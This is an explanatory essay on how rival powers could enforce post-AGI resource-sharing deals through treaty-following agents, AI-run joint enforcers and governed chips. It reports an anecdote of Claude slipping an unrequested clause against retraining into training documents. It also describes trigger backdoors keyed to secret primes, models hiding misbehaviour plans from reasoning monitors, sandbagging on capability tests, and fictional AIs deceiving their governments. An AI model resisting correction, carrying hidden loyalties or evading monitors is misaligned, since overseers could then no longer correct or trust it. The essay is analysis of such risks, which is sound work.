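Newer models are much more capable. O'Keefe and colleagues note that GPT-5 scores almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal AI. They also report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 later earned several A+ grades. A lack of legal knowledge seems unlikely to be the main obstacle for long.

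A more stubborn problem is that models may not use the method they describe. *Treaty-Following AI* summarises tests by Deeks and Hollis (2025), reported in *Large Language Models and International Law*, of how models handle customary international law, the rules that arise when states act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The models correctly explained how a lawyer should identify such a rule, and they gave plausible answers about particular rules. But when the researchers pressed them on how they had reached those answers, it turned out that they had run a general search of the literature and relied on sources such as reports from non-profit groups. They should have looked for evidence of what states themselves do and believe.

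Agents have less to search for in a written treaty than in custom, so this mistake might be rarer with a resource-sharing agreement. The result still means that B could not read the reasoning of A's agents and take it as a true record of how they decide. *Treaty-Following AI* offers a more practical standard, under which the parties would test the agents on many cases until both accepted the answers, however the agents reached them. That works as long as the orders the agents receive in practice resemble the test cases.

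An agent that reasons well can also be misled by false evidence. The Vienna Convention lets interpreters consider how the parties have applied a treaty since signing it, so either side could plant fake examples of this practice for agents to find or for developers to train on. *Treaty-Following AI* compares this with the Pravda network, a group of websites and accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least 33 per cent of the time. Both countries' agents would be safer if they used only records that both governments had authenticated.

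### Whether trained principles hold in new situations

An agent may know that an order breaches the treaty and carry it out anyway. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in models made by Anthropic, the AI company where they work. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training.

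| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

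The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of direct examples while using about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though their situations looked much less like the test. Their quality also mattered. As a last step in producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

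In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results.

If treaty training works the same way, training on thousands of examples of refused breaches would be less effective than training that also explains why the two countries made the agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* similarly argues, from a legal perspective, that a treaty that lists constraints without giving their purpose encourages agents to look for loopholes.

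These results are encouraging about the method, but a rate of 19 per cent is still high. Training on cases similar to the tests brought the blackmail rate of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, close to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than its successors in situations very different from those cases. The tests also differ from the treaty case in an important way, because they checked whether models would pursue their goals by unethical means, while a treaty-following agent would have to disobey a clear order from the government it was built to serve, and keep refusing even when given good arguments to comply.

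Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* than Kutasov and colleagues were seven months earlier. Lindsey writes that alignment training frequently fails to generalise, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected only a narrow range of situations. Both accounts can be true, since some kinds of training can generalise much better than the usual ones. But the usual result matters more for a treaty than the best one, because a rival would have to rely on whatever training the other government had actually done.

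An agent's refusal matters most when A has a decisive lead and orders it to seize everything, but this is also the hardest situation to rehearse. Inspectors can simulate the order, but A gains a real decisive lead only once, and an agent that can tell simulation from reality may act differently when the order is real. Carlsmith (2025) discusses a similar problem in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. He uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI that went rogue could really succeed, and asks how developers can get good behaviour there as well as in safe situations.

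### What a rival would have to verify

Before trusting A's agents, B would have to know how A trained them, which version A is running, whether every relevant agent is included, and whether any of them has a hidden loyalty to A's leaders.

To check the training, B would have to see A's data and methods, which are among the things A would least like B to copy. This is again Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests as a possible model the secure facilities where some companies let foreign governments inspect their source code without taking it away. The parties could also publish the standing instructions they give their agents, but B would still need proof that A's agents were running with those instructions.

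Good training doesn't help if A then runs a different model. B could compare the weights in A's data centres with those of an approved copy, and would have to repeat the comparison after every update. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, might help. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 conversations to examine how the values Claude expresses vary between models and languages. It notes that each model reflects a slightly different approach to training its character. If a treaty has Chinese and English texts, each new version of the model would therefore need testing in both languages.

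Deciding which agents a treaty should cover is partly political. If it covers only some government departments, A can give the forbidden work to a department outside it. If it covers all agents on A's territory, B has to look for private operators and hidden data centres. Developers already make exceptions to their own rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to the company's main public models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Governments would probably want similar exceptions for military and intelligence agents, the ones a rival would most want to include.

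A hidden loyalty would be harder still to find. A might train a model that follows the treaty in every test but obeys A's leaders when it receives a secret signal. B's inspectors could look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. But *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which developers penalised models for planning misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide the plans. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

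Inspectors could instead examine the calculations inside the model. Interpretability researchers, who study those calculations, once aimed to understand models completely. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has shifted towards work that can help safety within about eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their methods may well catch some hidden loyalties, but ruling them all out would take a nearly complete understanding of the model, which neither team still treats as its main goal.

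### Retraining, successors and a decisive lead

Unlike threats of punishment, treaty-following agents have the advantage of not depending on the other side's strength. Even if A grows a thousand times richer than B, agents that reliably refuse to cheat will still refuse. A remains constrained as long as it needs these agents to do its work, but it can retrain them to remove the constraint or replace them with agents that never had it.

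Retraining is becoming cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception. The agents proposed their own training methods and tested each by training a model for about half an hour on a single H200 chip. Their best methods greatly reduced the bad behaviour with little harm to the models' general abilities, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This work aimed to make models safer, and nobody has shown that removing well-designed treaty training from the largest models would be as easy. But whoever runs such a process chooses which behaviour to reward, so a government that held the weights could try to train its agents to obey orders to breach the treaty.

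The government might not even need to undo the training. Developers can keep a copy of a model from before they teach it how to behave, and Kutasov and colleagues began some of their experiments from such a version. A could store one secretly, or train a new model from scratch without binding it to the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* considers requiring the agents that do a government's AI research to ensure that every later model follows the treaty too. It warns that this might require giving the agents so much access and authority that few states would accept it, and that misaligned agents could abuse that power.

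A milder reply is that treaty-following research agents would refuse to help build an unbound model. If AI did most AI research, their refusal could slow a government down considerably. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. If AI help makes the work ten times as fast, a project that would take one month with AI would take ten months without it, longer than the 6.9 months the leader needs to respond in Gan's example.

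There is a little evidence that a model might resist such work. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026), Lundqvist, a LessWrong user, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make another model more willing to accept correction. Claude added an unrequested clause saying that a model may decline to carry out changes it finds abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many of the documents it was trained on. This is a single anecdote, and Lundqvist found the clause and could presumably delete it, but it suggests that a research agent could obstruct a project without openly refusing.

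The reply fails, though, if the government has even one capable agent that is not bound by the treaty, because it can run as many copies of that agent as its compute allows. The government could also disguise the project. Much of the code for training a model is the same whatever the model is meant to learn, so an agent asked to improve that code may be unable to tell what it is for. Human engineers could also do some of the work, since retraining an existing model takes far less effort than inventing a new one.

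An agent strict enough to close these gaps would create a different danger, because it would have to refuse any retraining that might weaken its commitment to the treaty, including attempts to correct a mistake in how it interprets the treaty. Developers generally want to be able to correct their models because they cannot be sure they trained them well the first time. The countries could allow only changes that both approved, but A would still hold the weights and could make a change without asking.

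If A and B were near parity, treaty-following agents could still help a lot. They would stop breaches that no leader had ordered, and an official who wanted to cheat would have to involve engineers and data centres, which B might detect in time. If A had a recoverable lead, the agents would help only if getting round them took longer than B needed to respond. If A already had an unbound copy in storage, getting round them might take only days.

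If A has a decisive lead, B has no useful response, so the outcome depends on whether A's government wants to retrain or replace its agents. If that government values resources logarithmically, it will be only mildly tempted, and a modest obstacle or a few reluctant engineers might deter it. A government that values resources linearly would be much harder to deter. Training agents to refuse treaty breaches could restrain such a government only if the agents had force of their own, or if no single country could change their weights.

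## An enforcement force run by jointly built AI

An agent that refuses an order withholds only its own work. Forethought describes two stronger arrangements. In one, each country installs AI that damages the country's own assets if its government breaks the agreement. In the other, the countries jointly build an impartial military force controlled by AI that is bound to enforce the agreement. Such a force comes close to the higher authority that rival states lack.

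### Systems that punish their own side

The precedent for the first arrangement is Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation with very little human involvement. Forethought thinks an AI version could be far less crude because it could answer a small breach with a small penalty. A government could use such a system to punish a rival's breaches or its own.

Suppose that country A has won the race and holds all 10,000 units of resources in Forethought's example, half of which it owes to country B. B is too weak to collect. If A refuses to pay, a system inside A's power stations and data centres starts to destroy them. Once the damage exceeds half of A's holdings, A has less than the 5,000 units it would have kept by paying, so it is worse off however it values resources, as long as it prefers more to less. A might still gamble on the system failing. But if the system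 would destroy nine tenths of A's holdings, a government with logarithmic values is better off paying whenever the system has more than a 30 per cent chance of working. With linear values, the threshold is 56 per cent.

Like an agent's refusal, this penalty does not depend on B's strength, but it does depend on the size of A's economy. If A's holdings double to 20,000 units and nobody connects the new half to the system, the system can destroy only 9,000. A would then keep 11,000 by cheating and 10,000 by honoring the agreement, so a single doubling is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

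Accidents are another problem. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as odd weather have led to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. If a self-punishing system had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 40 per cent. Leskelä also thinks that simple automatic devices suit destructive threats better than complicated contracts. A resource-sharing agreement is a complicated contract, and destroying A's factories would not compensate B.

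### A force that both sides build

A joint enforcer could take what A owes and hand it to B. It would also be harder for A to switch off, because A's engineers would not be the only people with access to it.

Forethought says a "world police" has never been feasible because a force strong enough to be credible is also the most valuable thing in the world to capture, and human commanders have home countries and can take bribes. Forethought hopes that putting an AI in control of the force would change this, since two powers that designed the AI together could in principle make its motivations tamper-proof and easy to verify.

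The powers could also merge more gradually, by centralising functions that each now performs separately. Forethought's example is the European Union, whose members merged trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make conflict less thinkable. If one agency made chips for both A and B, a government that left would have to build its own factories before it could race. Merging makes leaving harder, but a country could still leave, as Britain left the EU, and with AGI it could replace what it lost much faster than Britain could. Merging therefore helps mainly while the other side can still use the delay to respond. It would constrain a power in the lead more if the shared function were the most advanced AI itself. Forethought says Goldstein and Salib (2025) have proposed that major powers develop such AI jointly.

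### Why such a body could last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues in detail that an AI-run institution could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument is mostly about whether this is feasible, rather than how likely it is. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that rivals could use this durability to solve commitment problems by designing AI that embodies a compromise between them and giving it the military means to enforce that compromise.

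The institution first has to store its goals without error. Computers can do this by keeping several copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy of a bit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, three copies will give the wrong answer about three times in a million, and five copies about once in a hundred million. These figures assume that errors are independent. An earthquake could damage every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies in many places. A written treaty would still leave gaps, so the parties could store an AI that had discussed many borderline cases with both of them, and start a fresh copy of it whenever a dispute arose.

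It then needs AI that carries out those goals faithfully. This assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, and that the goals survive as the AI learns about a changing world. Error correction does not prevent goals from drifting, because they can change even when the computer works correctly. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests resetting systems often to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and checking before a major decision whether several fresh copies agree when briefed differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift, but they are less certain of this part of the argument than of the rest.

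They make the alignment problem easier by assuming that the institution can ban competing AI, which lets it use slower systems that its builders have studied thoroughly. A joint enforcer would not have this option at first. While A and B were still improving their own AI, it would have to keep up with them, perhaps by using systems that nobody had had time to study.

Finally, the institution must be able to prevent disruption. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that it has "uncontested military and economic dominance". It could then run more loyal AIs than there are people, and watch anyone who might build weapons of mass destruction, found a rival power or leave for space. The argument is convincing for an enforcer that is already dominant, but it gives much less reason to expect that an enforcer only somewhat stronger than A would remain stronger.

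### How much of the growth the enforcer needs

Leskelä discusses a jointly built arbitrator whose main job is to check whether AI systems mean to keep their promises. It would have to remain far more capable than the systems it judged, so it would need to keep growing on resources they supplied. A military enforcer would also need to keep growing on those resources to remain far more capable than the systems it policed.

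If an enforcer starts out twice as strong as A but doubles in strength every nine months while A doubles every six, A catches up after 18 months. By then A has doubled three times, from 1 to 8, and the enforcer has doubled twice, from 2 to 8. After that, A is stronger.

To stay twice as strong, the enforcer must gain two units of strength for every unit that A gains, or two thirds of their combined growth. An enforcer *k* times as strong as A needs *k*/(*k* + 1) of it. How much of this A must supply depends on how fast the enforcer can grow without help. Let *g* be A's growth rate before it contributes anything, *e* the enforcer's own growth rate, and *s* the share of its growth that A hands over. A then grows at (1 − *s*)*g*. The enforcer grows at *e* + *sg*/*k*, because A's contribution goes to a body *k* times A's size. The two rates are equal when

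*s* = (*k*/(*k* + 1)) × (1 − *e*/*g*)

In the example, *k* is 2 and *e*/*g* is 6/9, so A must hand over two ninths of its growth, or about 22 per cent. Both would then double roughly every 7.7 months. If the enforcer could not grow by itself, A would have to hand over two thirds. If A contributed only 10 per cent, it would still draw level, but after about 37 months instead of 18.

If A stops contributing, the original growth rates return and the enforcer has 18 months to notice and act. This period shrinks as growth speeds up. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, suggests that an economy run by robots might at first double in about a year and eventually in a few weeks. If A doubled every six days and the enforcer every nine, the enforcer would have 18 days.

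The contributions would also change who wanted to sign. If A and B are equal and the enforcer must be twice as strong as either, it could need half of everything, leaving each country 2,500 of Forethought's 10,000 units. If the countries value resources logarithmically, both would still much prefer this to an even chance of winning the race. If they value resources linearly, that chance is worth about 5,000 units and neither would sign. Half is a high estimate because the enforcer has to match armies, not whole economies, but countries can quickly convert factories to make weapons. Leskelä worries that an arbitrator might use more resources than the cooperation it made possible was worth. It might need fewer resources once the parties had settled into stable cooperation, but an agreement to share growing wealth gives the leader a new reason to cheat every year.

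### Whether either side could check it

Joint design does make verification easier in one way. Both countries would watch the enforcer's training from the beginning, so A would not have to open up its most secret systems. Leskelä thinks that builders of similar ability could be fairly confident that none of them had secretly biased an arbitrator they made together. But if A's researchers are a year ahead, they may be able to hide something in the design that B's researchers would not recognise. The two countries would therefore need to build the enforcer while their abilities were still similar.

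Reading the intentions of a finished system is much harder. Leskelä points out that the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet years of work on how they connect had left most of its functioning unexplained. Interpretability researchers can measure and alter everything inside an artificial network, which biologists cannot do with a worm. But Lindsey's account of Anthropic's priorities suggests that researchers are not close to ruling out every hidden loyalty.

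The parties could test the enforcer in simulated crises. *AGI and Lock-in* says this should work best when the testers are at least as capable as the system, but notes that there may be situations they cannot simulate. A could exploit this by training the enforcer to obey anyone who presents the two enormous prime factors of a particular number, and keeping those primes secret. Multiplying two such primes is quick, but recovering them from their product is extremely slow, so B's inspectors could run huge numbers of simulations without ever presenting the right primes. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising the system whenever it meets an input of this kind, and looking inside it for signs of such a plan. Both might work, though the supervisor would have to be free of the same flaw.

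More recent theory does not settle the matter. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that commitments are fully credible, and lists interpretability tools among the abilities that AIs might develop to make commitments credible. It also lists the written specification for a jointly trained AI as something to bargain over, so A and B would have to negotiate the enforcer's instructions as well as their shares.

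Even a perfect inspection is useless if A then runs a different system. Access to the machines that run the AI is better than a copy of its weights, but it would not reveal another version that A kept offline for later. Leskelä adds that an agent could change something important in its surroundings before making itself transparent. With a self-punishing system, A might present an AI that sincerely intends to carry out the punishment but is connected to explosives that don't work.

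A joint enforcer is less vulnerable to this kind of substitution. Each country could keep a reference copy of the weights, and both could install the AI on machines they guarded together. They would still have to check its weapons. If A's factories built most of the drones, for example, B would want to know whether the drones took orders from anyone besides the AI.

### A treaty AI designed by rival AIs

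In both endings of AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs design a treaty AI called Consensus-1. It replaces the two countries' existing AI, whereas Forethought's force would operate alongside it. The scenario explains how this replacement could work if developers knew how to align superintelligent AI. The two sides would design a new AI bound to obey the treaty, then install it throughout both countries while each monitored the other's progress. If one country defected when the process was 30 per cent complete, the new AI would already run 30 per cent of its infrastructure, and the country would have to fight that share as well as everything the other country had. If each country started with 100 units of strength, the defector would have 70 units against 130.

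The same arithmetic can be applied to a leader. Let A be *L* times as strong as B, and let *x* be the share of A's infrastructure that already runs the treaty AI. A can win only if *L*(1 − *x*) is greater than *Lx* + 1:

| Share of A's infrastructure running the treaty AI | Lead A needs to win |
| --- | --- |
| None | More than 1 time B's strength |
| 30% | More than 2.5 times |
| 40% | More than 5 times |
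| 50% or more | No lead is enough |

This design avoids the overtaking problem because the treaty AI runs A's own industry and grows with it. This works only if new machines also run the treaty AI, strength is roughly proportional to the machines each side controls, and A cannot retrain or replace the AI. In one ending of AI 2027, the AIs design chips that can run only Consensus-1. A footnote adds that the countries could replace their most important chips first, so that a country would lose a lot by defecting even early on.

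In both endings of AI 2027, the treaty deceives at least one of the governments that sign it. In the darker ending, neither country's AI is loyal to its makers. Consensus-1, a compromise between the two AIs, has no rival and kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its own government. Under the deal, the American AI, which is loyal, gets most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. The White House knows about this deal, but the public peace treaty hides it from Beijing. The mechanism that enforces the treaty also enforces the deal.

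In a sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs divide space 50/25/25 and build a Consensus-1 to enforce the split. Making enough of the special chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the treaty could collapse at any time. Even the AIs that designed Consensus-1 are not completely sure they gave it the right goals.

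These stories aren't evidence of how often such a project would go wrong, but they show a weakness in relying on the two sides' mutual suspicion. Each country's experts will look for bias towards the other country. If AIs do most of the technical work, the enforcer could pass both sides' checks because it is impartial between them, yet be loyal to neither. The long construction period is also a problem in the real world, because a country that gained a decisive lead before the enforcer was strong enough could stop building it.

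Kokotajlo has since proposed "Plan A", which has no central enforcer. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their introduction to an interview about the plan that each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the other countries were doing. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

### When the agreement itself is a mistake

An enforcer that nobody could stop would also enforce the agreement's mistakes. Suppose A and B divide space by volume, then discover that nearly all the usable energy is in A's half. A force that B had helped pay for would then hold B to a bad bargain. Countries that never signed the agreement would be subject to the force too. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, and that an institution might halt progress in philosophy or technology to keep its original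 goals from drifting.

Forethought suggests expiry dates for deals between great powers. It also suggests rules for voiding agreements and caps on what people can commit, mainly for deals between individuals. All three safeguards could apply to A and B, but each would weaken enforcement in a different way.

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it also ends the enforcer's authority, so the countries would again race to be the stronger one at renewal. They could instruct the enforcer to keep applying the old shares until both had agreed on new ones. That would protect B, but A could then block any correction that favoured B, so the mistake might become permanent.

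Voiding rules would let the parties out of an agreement that was clearly unwise given what they knew when they signed it. Forethought suggests that they could name a future AI model as the judge. The judge would have to distinguish a real mistake from ordinary regret at having to share after winning the race, and A would have every reason to present its regret as a mistake. Asking for a ruling is also much safer for A than breaking the agreement, because A loses nothing if the judge says no. Whoever trained or advised the judge could release A from its debt without using force, so the judge would be open to capture, as the world police would be.

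A cap limits how much anyone can lose. Forethought's example is 10 per cent of a person's eventual claim on future resources. If A and B each agreed to pool 10 per cent of what they ended up with and split the pool evenly, the winner would finish with about 9,500 units and the loser with about 500. At even odds, this deal is worth 3.34 to each country on the logarithmic scale, compared with 3.70 for an even split of everything and 2 for no deal. The cap also reduces the temptation to cheat, because the winner would gain only 500 units by doing so. But the winner would still be strong enough to ignore the enforcer, since it would hold 9,000 units outside the pool, while an enforcer that received the whole pool would have just 1,000.

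Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests a more flexible approach in the discussion of Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026). The parties would agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser actors in the future to interpret them fairly. This would avoid some early mistakes, but it would make verification harder. B can test whether an enforcer will hand over half of A's income, but it is much harder to test what the enforcer will consider fair in fifty years.

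### One joint superintelligence

OscarD, another participant in that discussion, would prefer that the United States and China build a single superintelligence to coordinate the use of all resources, instead of dividing the future between them. Each country would have some influence over its values. They might agree on a few moral principles, or on a process of moral reflection, and train the superintelligence on both Western and Chinese texts. Each side presumably believes that an honest process would prove it right, so both could expect to do well.

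OscarD is worried that two powers expanding into space would threaten each other, fight, or waste resources in the rush to claim them. A single agent that gave weight to both sets of values could compromise more easily than two separate agents. There would also be no separate share for the leader to withhold. OscarD notes that the parties might have needed to build a similar AI anyway to enforce a different deal.

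However, the proposal makes a mistake more harmful. Forethought values having at least two systems partly because people can compare them and leave one for the other, which would be impossible with a single superintelligence. The two governments' optimism is also a poor basis for the plan, because their expectations conflict. At least one of them is likely to be disappointed and to want to withdraw when it no longer can. The plan also doesn't address the period before the joint system is finished, when either country might continue a secret project.

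Michael Dickens replies that if the two countries were willing to cooperate this closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe. A pause would give them time to learn how to inspect an AI enforcer before they had to trust one. But the pause would also need enforcing, and since the two governments couldn't yet trust an AI to do that, they would need tools simple enough for both to check.

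## AI chips that enforce agreed rules

An AI chip is much easier to check than an AI model. Engineers can compare a finished chip with its design, and developers need thousands of chips to train a large model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes fitting each AI chip with a small security system that reports how its owner has used it and, if the parties to an agreement wish, blocks uses they have banned. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work, which develops an idea of David Dalrymple's.

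Petrie and colleagues want hardware to check whether each side keeps the agreed rules for its chips. Ideally, a neutral inspector would do this, seeing everything each side did with its chips and telling the other side only whether it had complied, but they doubt the major powers could agree on one. The hardware could limit how each party trains and runs AI, which would slow a race for a decisive lead, and it could give every party lasting access to the resulting models. It could not verify whether a country had paid its rival half its income.

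### The parts of a governed chip

The central part is the guarantee processor, a second chip that all data and instructions pass through on their way into or out of the AI chip. It can also read some of what is happening inside the AI chip, and it can encrypt whatever leaves the AI chip so that only a chosen recipient can read it. Its design would be public, so that either side's experts could look for flaws.

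A tamper-protected enclosure surrounds both chips and their memory. If someone tries to open it, a sensor triggers a mechanism that wipes every secret stored inside. The parties could also have this mechanism permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

One of the secrets is a private key, a number that the guarantee processor uses to sign its statements. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which device signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. Attestation depends on these signatures, so a device that has lost its key can no longer attest to anything. Many devices can also combine their records into a single statement. For example, thousands of chips could jointly certify that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train,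 without revealing the exact amount or the method. A rival would learn little more than that the developer had kept to the limit, which would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

The rules are in the guarantee processor's firmware, its built-in software. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each processor should block its AI chip unless, about every three months, it installs an update signed by the parties. These updates would fix faults and let the parties revise rules that AI progress had made obsolete. The processor would also have to reject older firmware. Otherwise an owner could install the new rules, prove that it had done so, and then go back to the old ones.

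Some versions don't need a newly designed chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofitting existing chips, changing only their firmware or software, and using a server's network card as the guarantee processor.

### One training run

Suppose countries A and B agree that nobody may use more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model unless both governments approve. A company in A wants to use three times that many. Its 100,000 governed chips each perform 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the training run would take about 174 days and reach the limit on day 58.

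Before training starts, each guarantee processor proves to the others that its enclosure is intact and its rules are current. The processors then encrypt the traffic between them. A chip that cannot prove this cannot join the cluster, so the company cannot secretly add ungoverned chips to speed up training.

The company sends both governments a request stating how much computation it plans to use and which safety tests the model will take. If B does not sign, the company can still start, but the processors keep a running total and stop the work on day 58. The company might then save the half-trained model and present the rest of the training as a new run. To prevent this, the weights would have to leave the cluster encrypted, with a signed record of the operations already performed, so that the count for any later run would start at 10<sup>27</sup> instead of zero.

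If both governments sign, the run continues past day 58. The rules could still require a test of the model's abilities every week or two, and halt the training if the model scored above an agreed level. Petrie and colleagues warn that such testing is a hard, unsolved problem, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a test. When the run ends, the processors release the weights in a form that only approved devices can decrypt.

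It is easier for a chip to count operations than to check whether a use is acceptable, because acceptability often depends on what happens after the computation. For example, a model that searches software for security flaws does the same calculations whether its owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Chips that report and chips that block

If the chips could only report on the run, training would continue past day 58, but A could no longer produce a signed statement that all its runs had stayed within the limit. B would treat the missing statement as a breach and stop complying too. Aarne and Petrie call this a verification-based agreement, as opposed to a ruleset-based agreement, in which the chips themselves block the forbidden run.

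Rules built into chips look stronger than verification, since a government cannot escape them just by announcing that it has left the treaty. They would also block forbidden work wherever the chips ended up. Under a verification-based agreement, one government could move some of its chips to a secret data centre and tell the other that they had been lost in transit, which would be hard to disprove if a few really did go missing every year.

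Aarne and Petrie nonetheless think that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. Suppose A secretly discovers a flaw that frees all its chips at once, and B finds out two weeks later. If the chips only report violations, B can restart its own programme that day, so A gains a two-week head start. If the chips block violations, B must first find a way to break into its own hardware. If that takes six months, A's head start grows to six and a half months. Better protection makes B wait longer, even though B kept to the agreement. A could also refuse to sign an update that would release B's chips. A's chance of winning could then rise well above the roughly three-in-four level at which Aarne and Petrie's stability model breaks down.

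Each side could hold a key that frees its own chips from the ruleset in an emergency. This would remove B's disadvantage, but either side could then use its key at any time, so the ruleset would be no more binding than a verification-based agreement.

One danger of verification is that each side keeps a huge amount of unrestricted computing power, which both can turn to forbidden work immediately if the agreement collapses. Aarne and Petrie think the prospect of the violent race that would follow might deter a breach. The exception is when breaking the rules even briefly could bring a decisive lead, since even a quick response by B would then come too late. With near-real-time monitoring, A would have to gain that lead within hours, which they did not find plausible in April 2025. This is much less reassuring in an intelligence explosion, the situation that a resource-sharing agreement most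 needs to survive.

They also suggest a compromise, in which chips would block a few especially dangerous kinds of training and report on the rest.

### Building hardware that both sides trust

All of this assumes that neither side has hidden a way round the rules in the hardware. Some observers believe that the US National Security Agency did something similar by deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Publishing a design helps, but reviewers can miss a subtle weakness, particularly in physical defences, which are harder to analyse mathematically than software. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that wary governments might insist on designing some parts together from scratch and justifying each choice to the other side's engineers, since a choice that nobody could justify would be a warning sign.

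Rivals who could not work together that closely could duplicate the parts instead. Every output would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if they disagreed. A secret weakness in A's processor would then be useless unless B's had the same one. Other countries could also trust the device as long as they believed that A and B were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie imagine that duplication would raise the extra cost from perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. But either bloc could stop the other's chips by building a processor that started to disagree on command.

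The enclosure needs similar treatment, because it protects the circuit that compares the two processors. The blocs could put one enclosure inside another. Alternatively, each could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a strong reason to build them well. Building each other's guarantee processors would be a mistake, because each bloc could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips.

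A factory could secretly depart from a sound design, so Aarne and Petrie would have representatives of both blocs watch production, using machines that made only the approved design. The overseers would send the finished chips to testing sites at random. They would also distribute them to customers at random, so that a government could not arrange to buy a batch it had sabotaged. They would examine a small sample, say one chip in 1,000, much more thoroughly.

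If *n* chips are compromised and examiners pick each chip with probability *p*, the chance that they pick at least one of the compromised chips is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. (Aarne and Petrie give the same formula but mislabel it as the chance of picking none.) With *p* at 1/1,000, the odds are:

| Compromised chips | Chance that examiners pick at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
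| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

How well sampling works depends on what the cheat is trying to do. Secretly training a powerful model takes many chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worry about groups of around 5,000 chips in separate data centres working together on one forbidden run. Sampling would almost certainly expose a group of that size. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model's weights might take only one compromised device, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

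The odds also depend on examiners recognising every compromised chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 falls from 63 to 39 per cent. Even perfect examiners would need to look at about one chip in 34 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. That would be expensive, because the most thorough examination may destroy the chip.

The chips would also need monitoring after delivery. Aarne and Petrie do not expect early enclosures to be safe from an owner with unlimited time and access, so they propose a register of chips, cameras in data centres and random inspections. Devices could also log when they had been switched off, and inspectors would ask why. Each country's intelligence agencies would presumably look for secret sites too.

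### Sharing a model that nobody can take back

Limits on training can only protect a future division of the gains from AGI, but the same hardware could also deliver some of those gains early. A would send B an encrypted trained model that only governed chips in B's own data centres could decrypt. B could then use the model privately, and Petrie and colleagues describe this access as irrevocable. A would be assured that B could not copy the weights, retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

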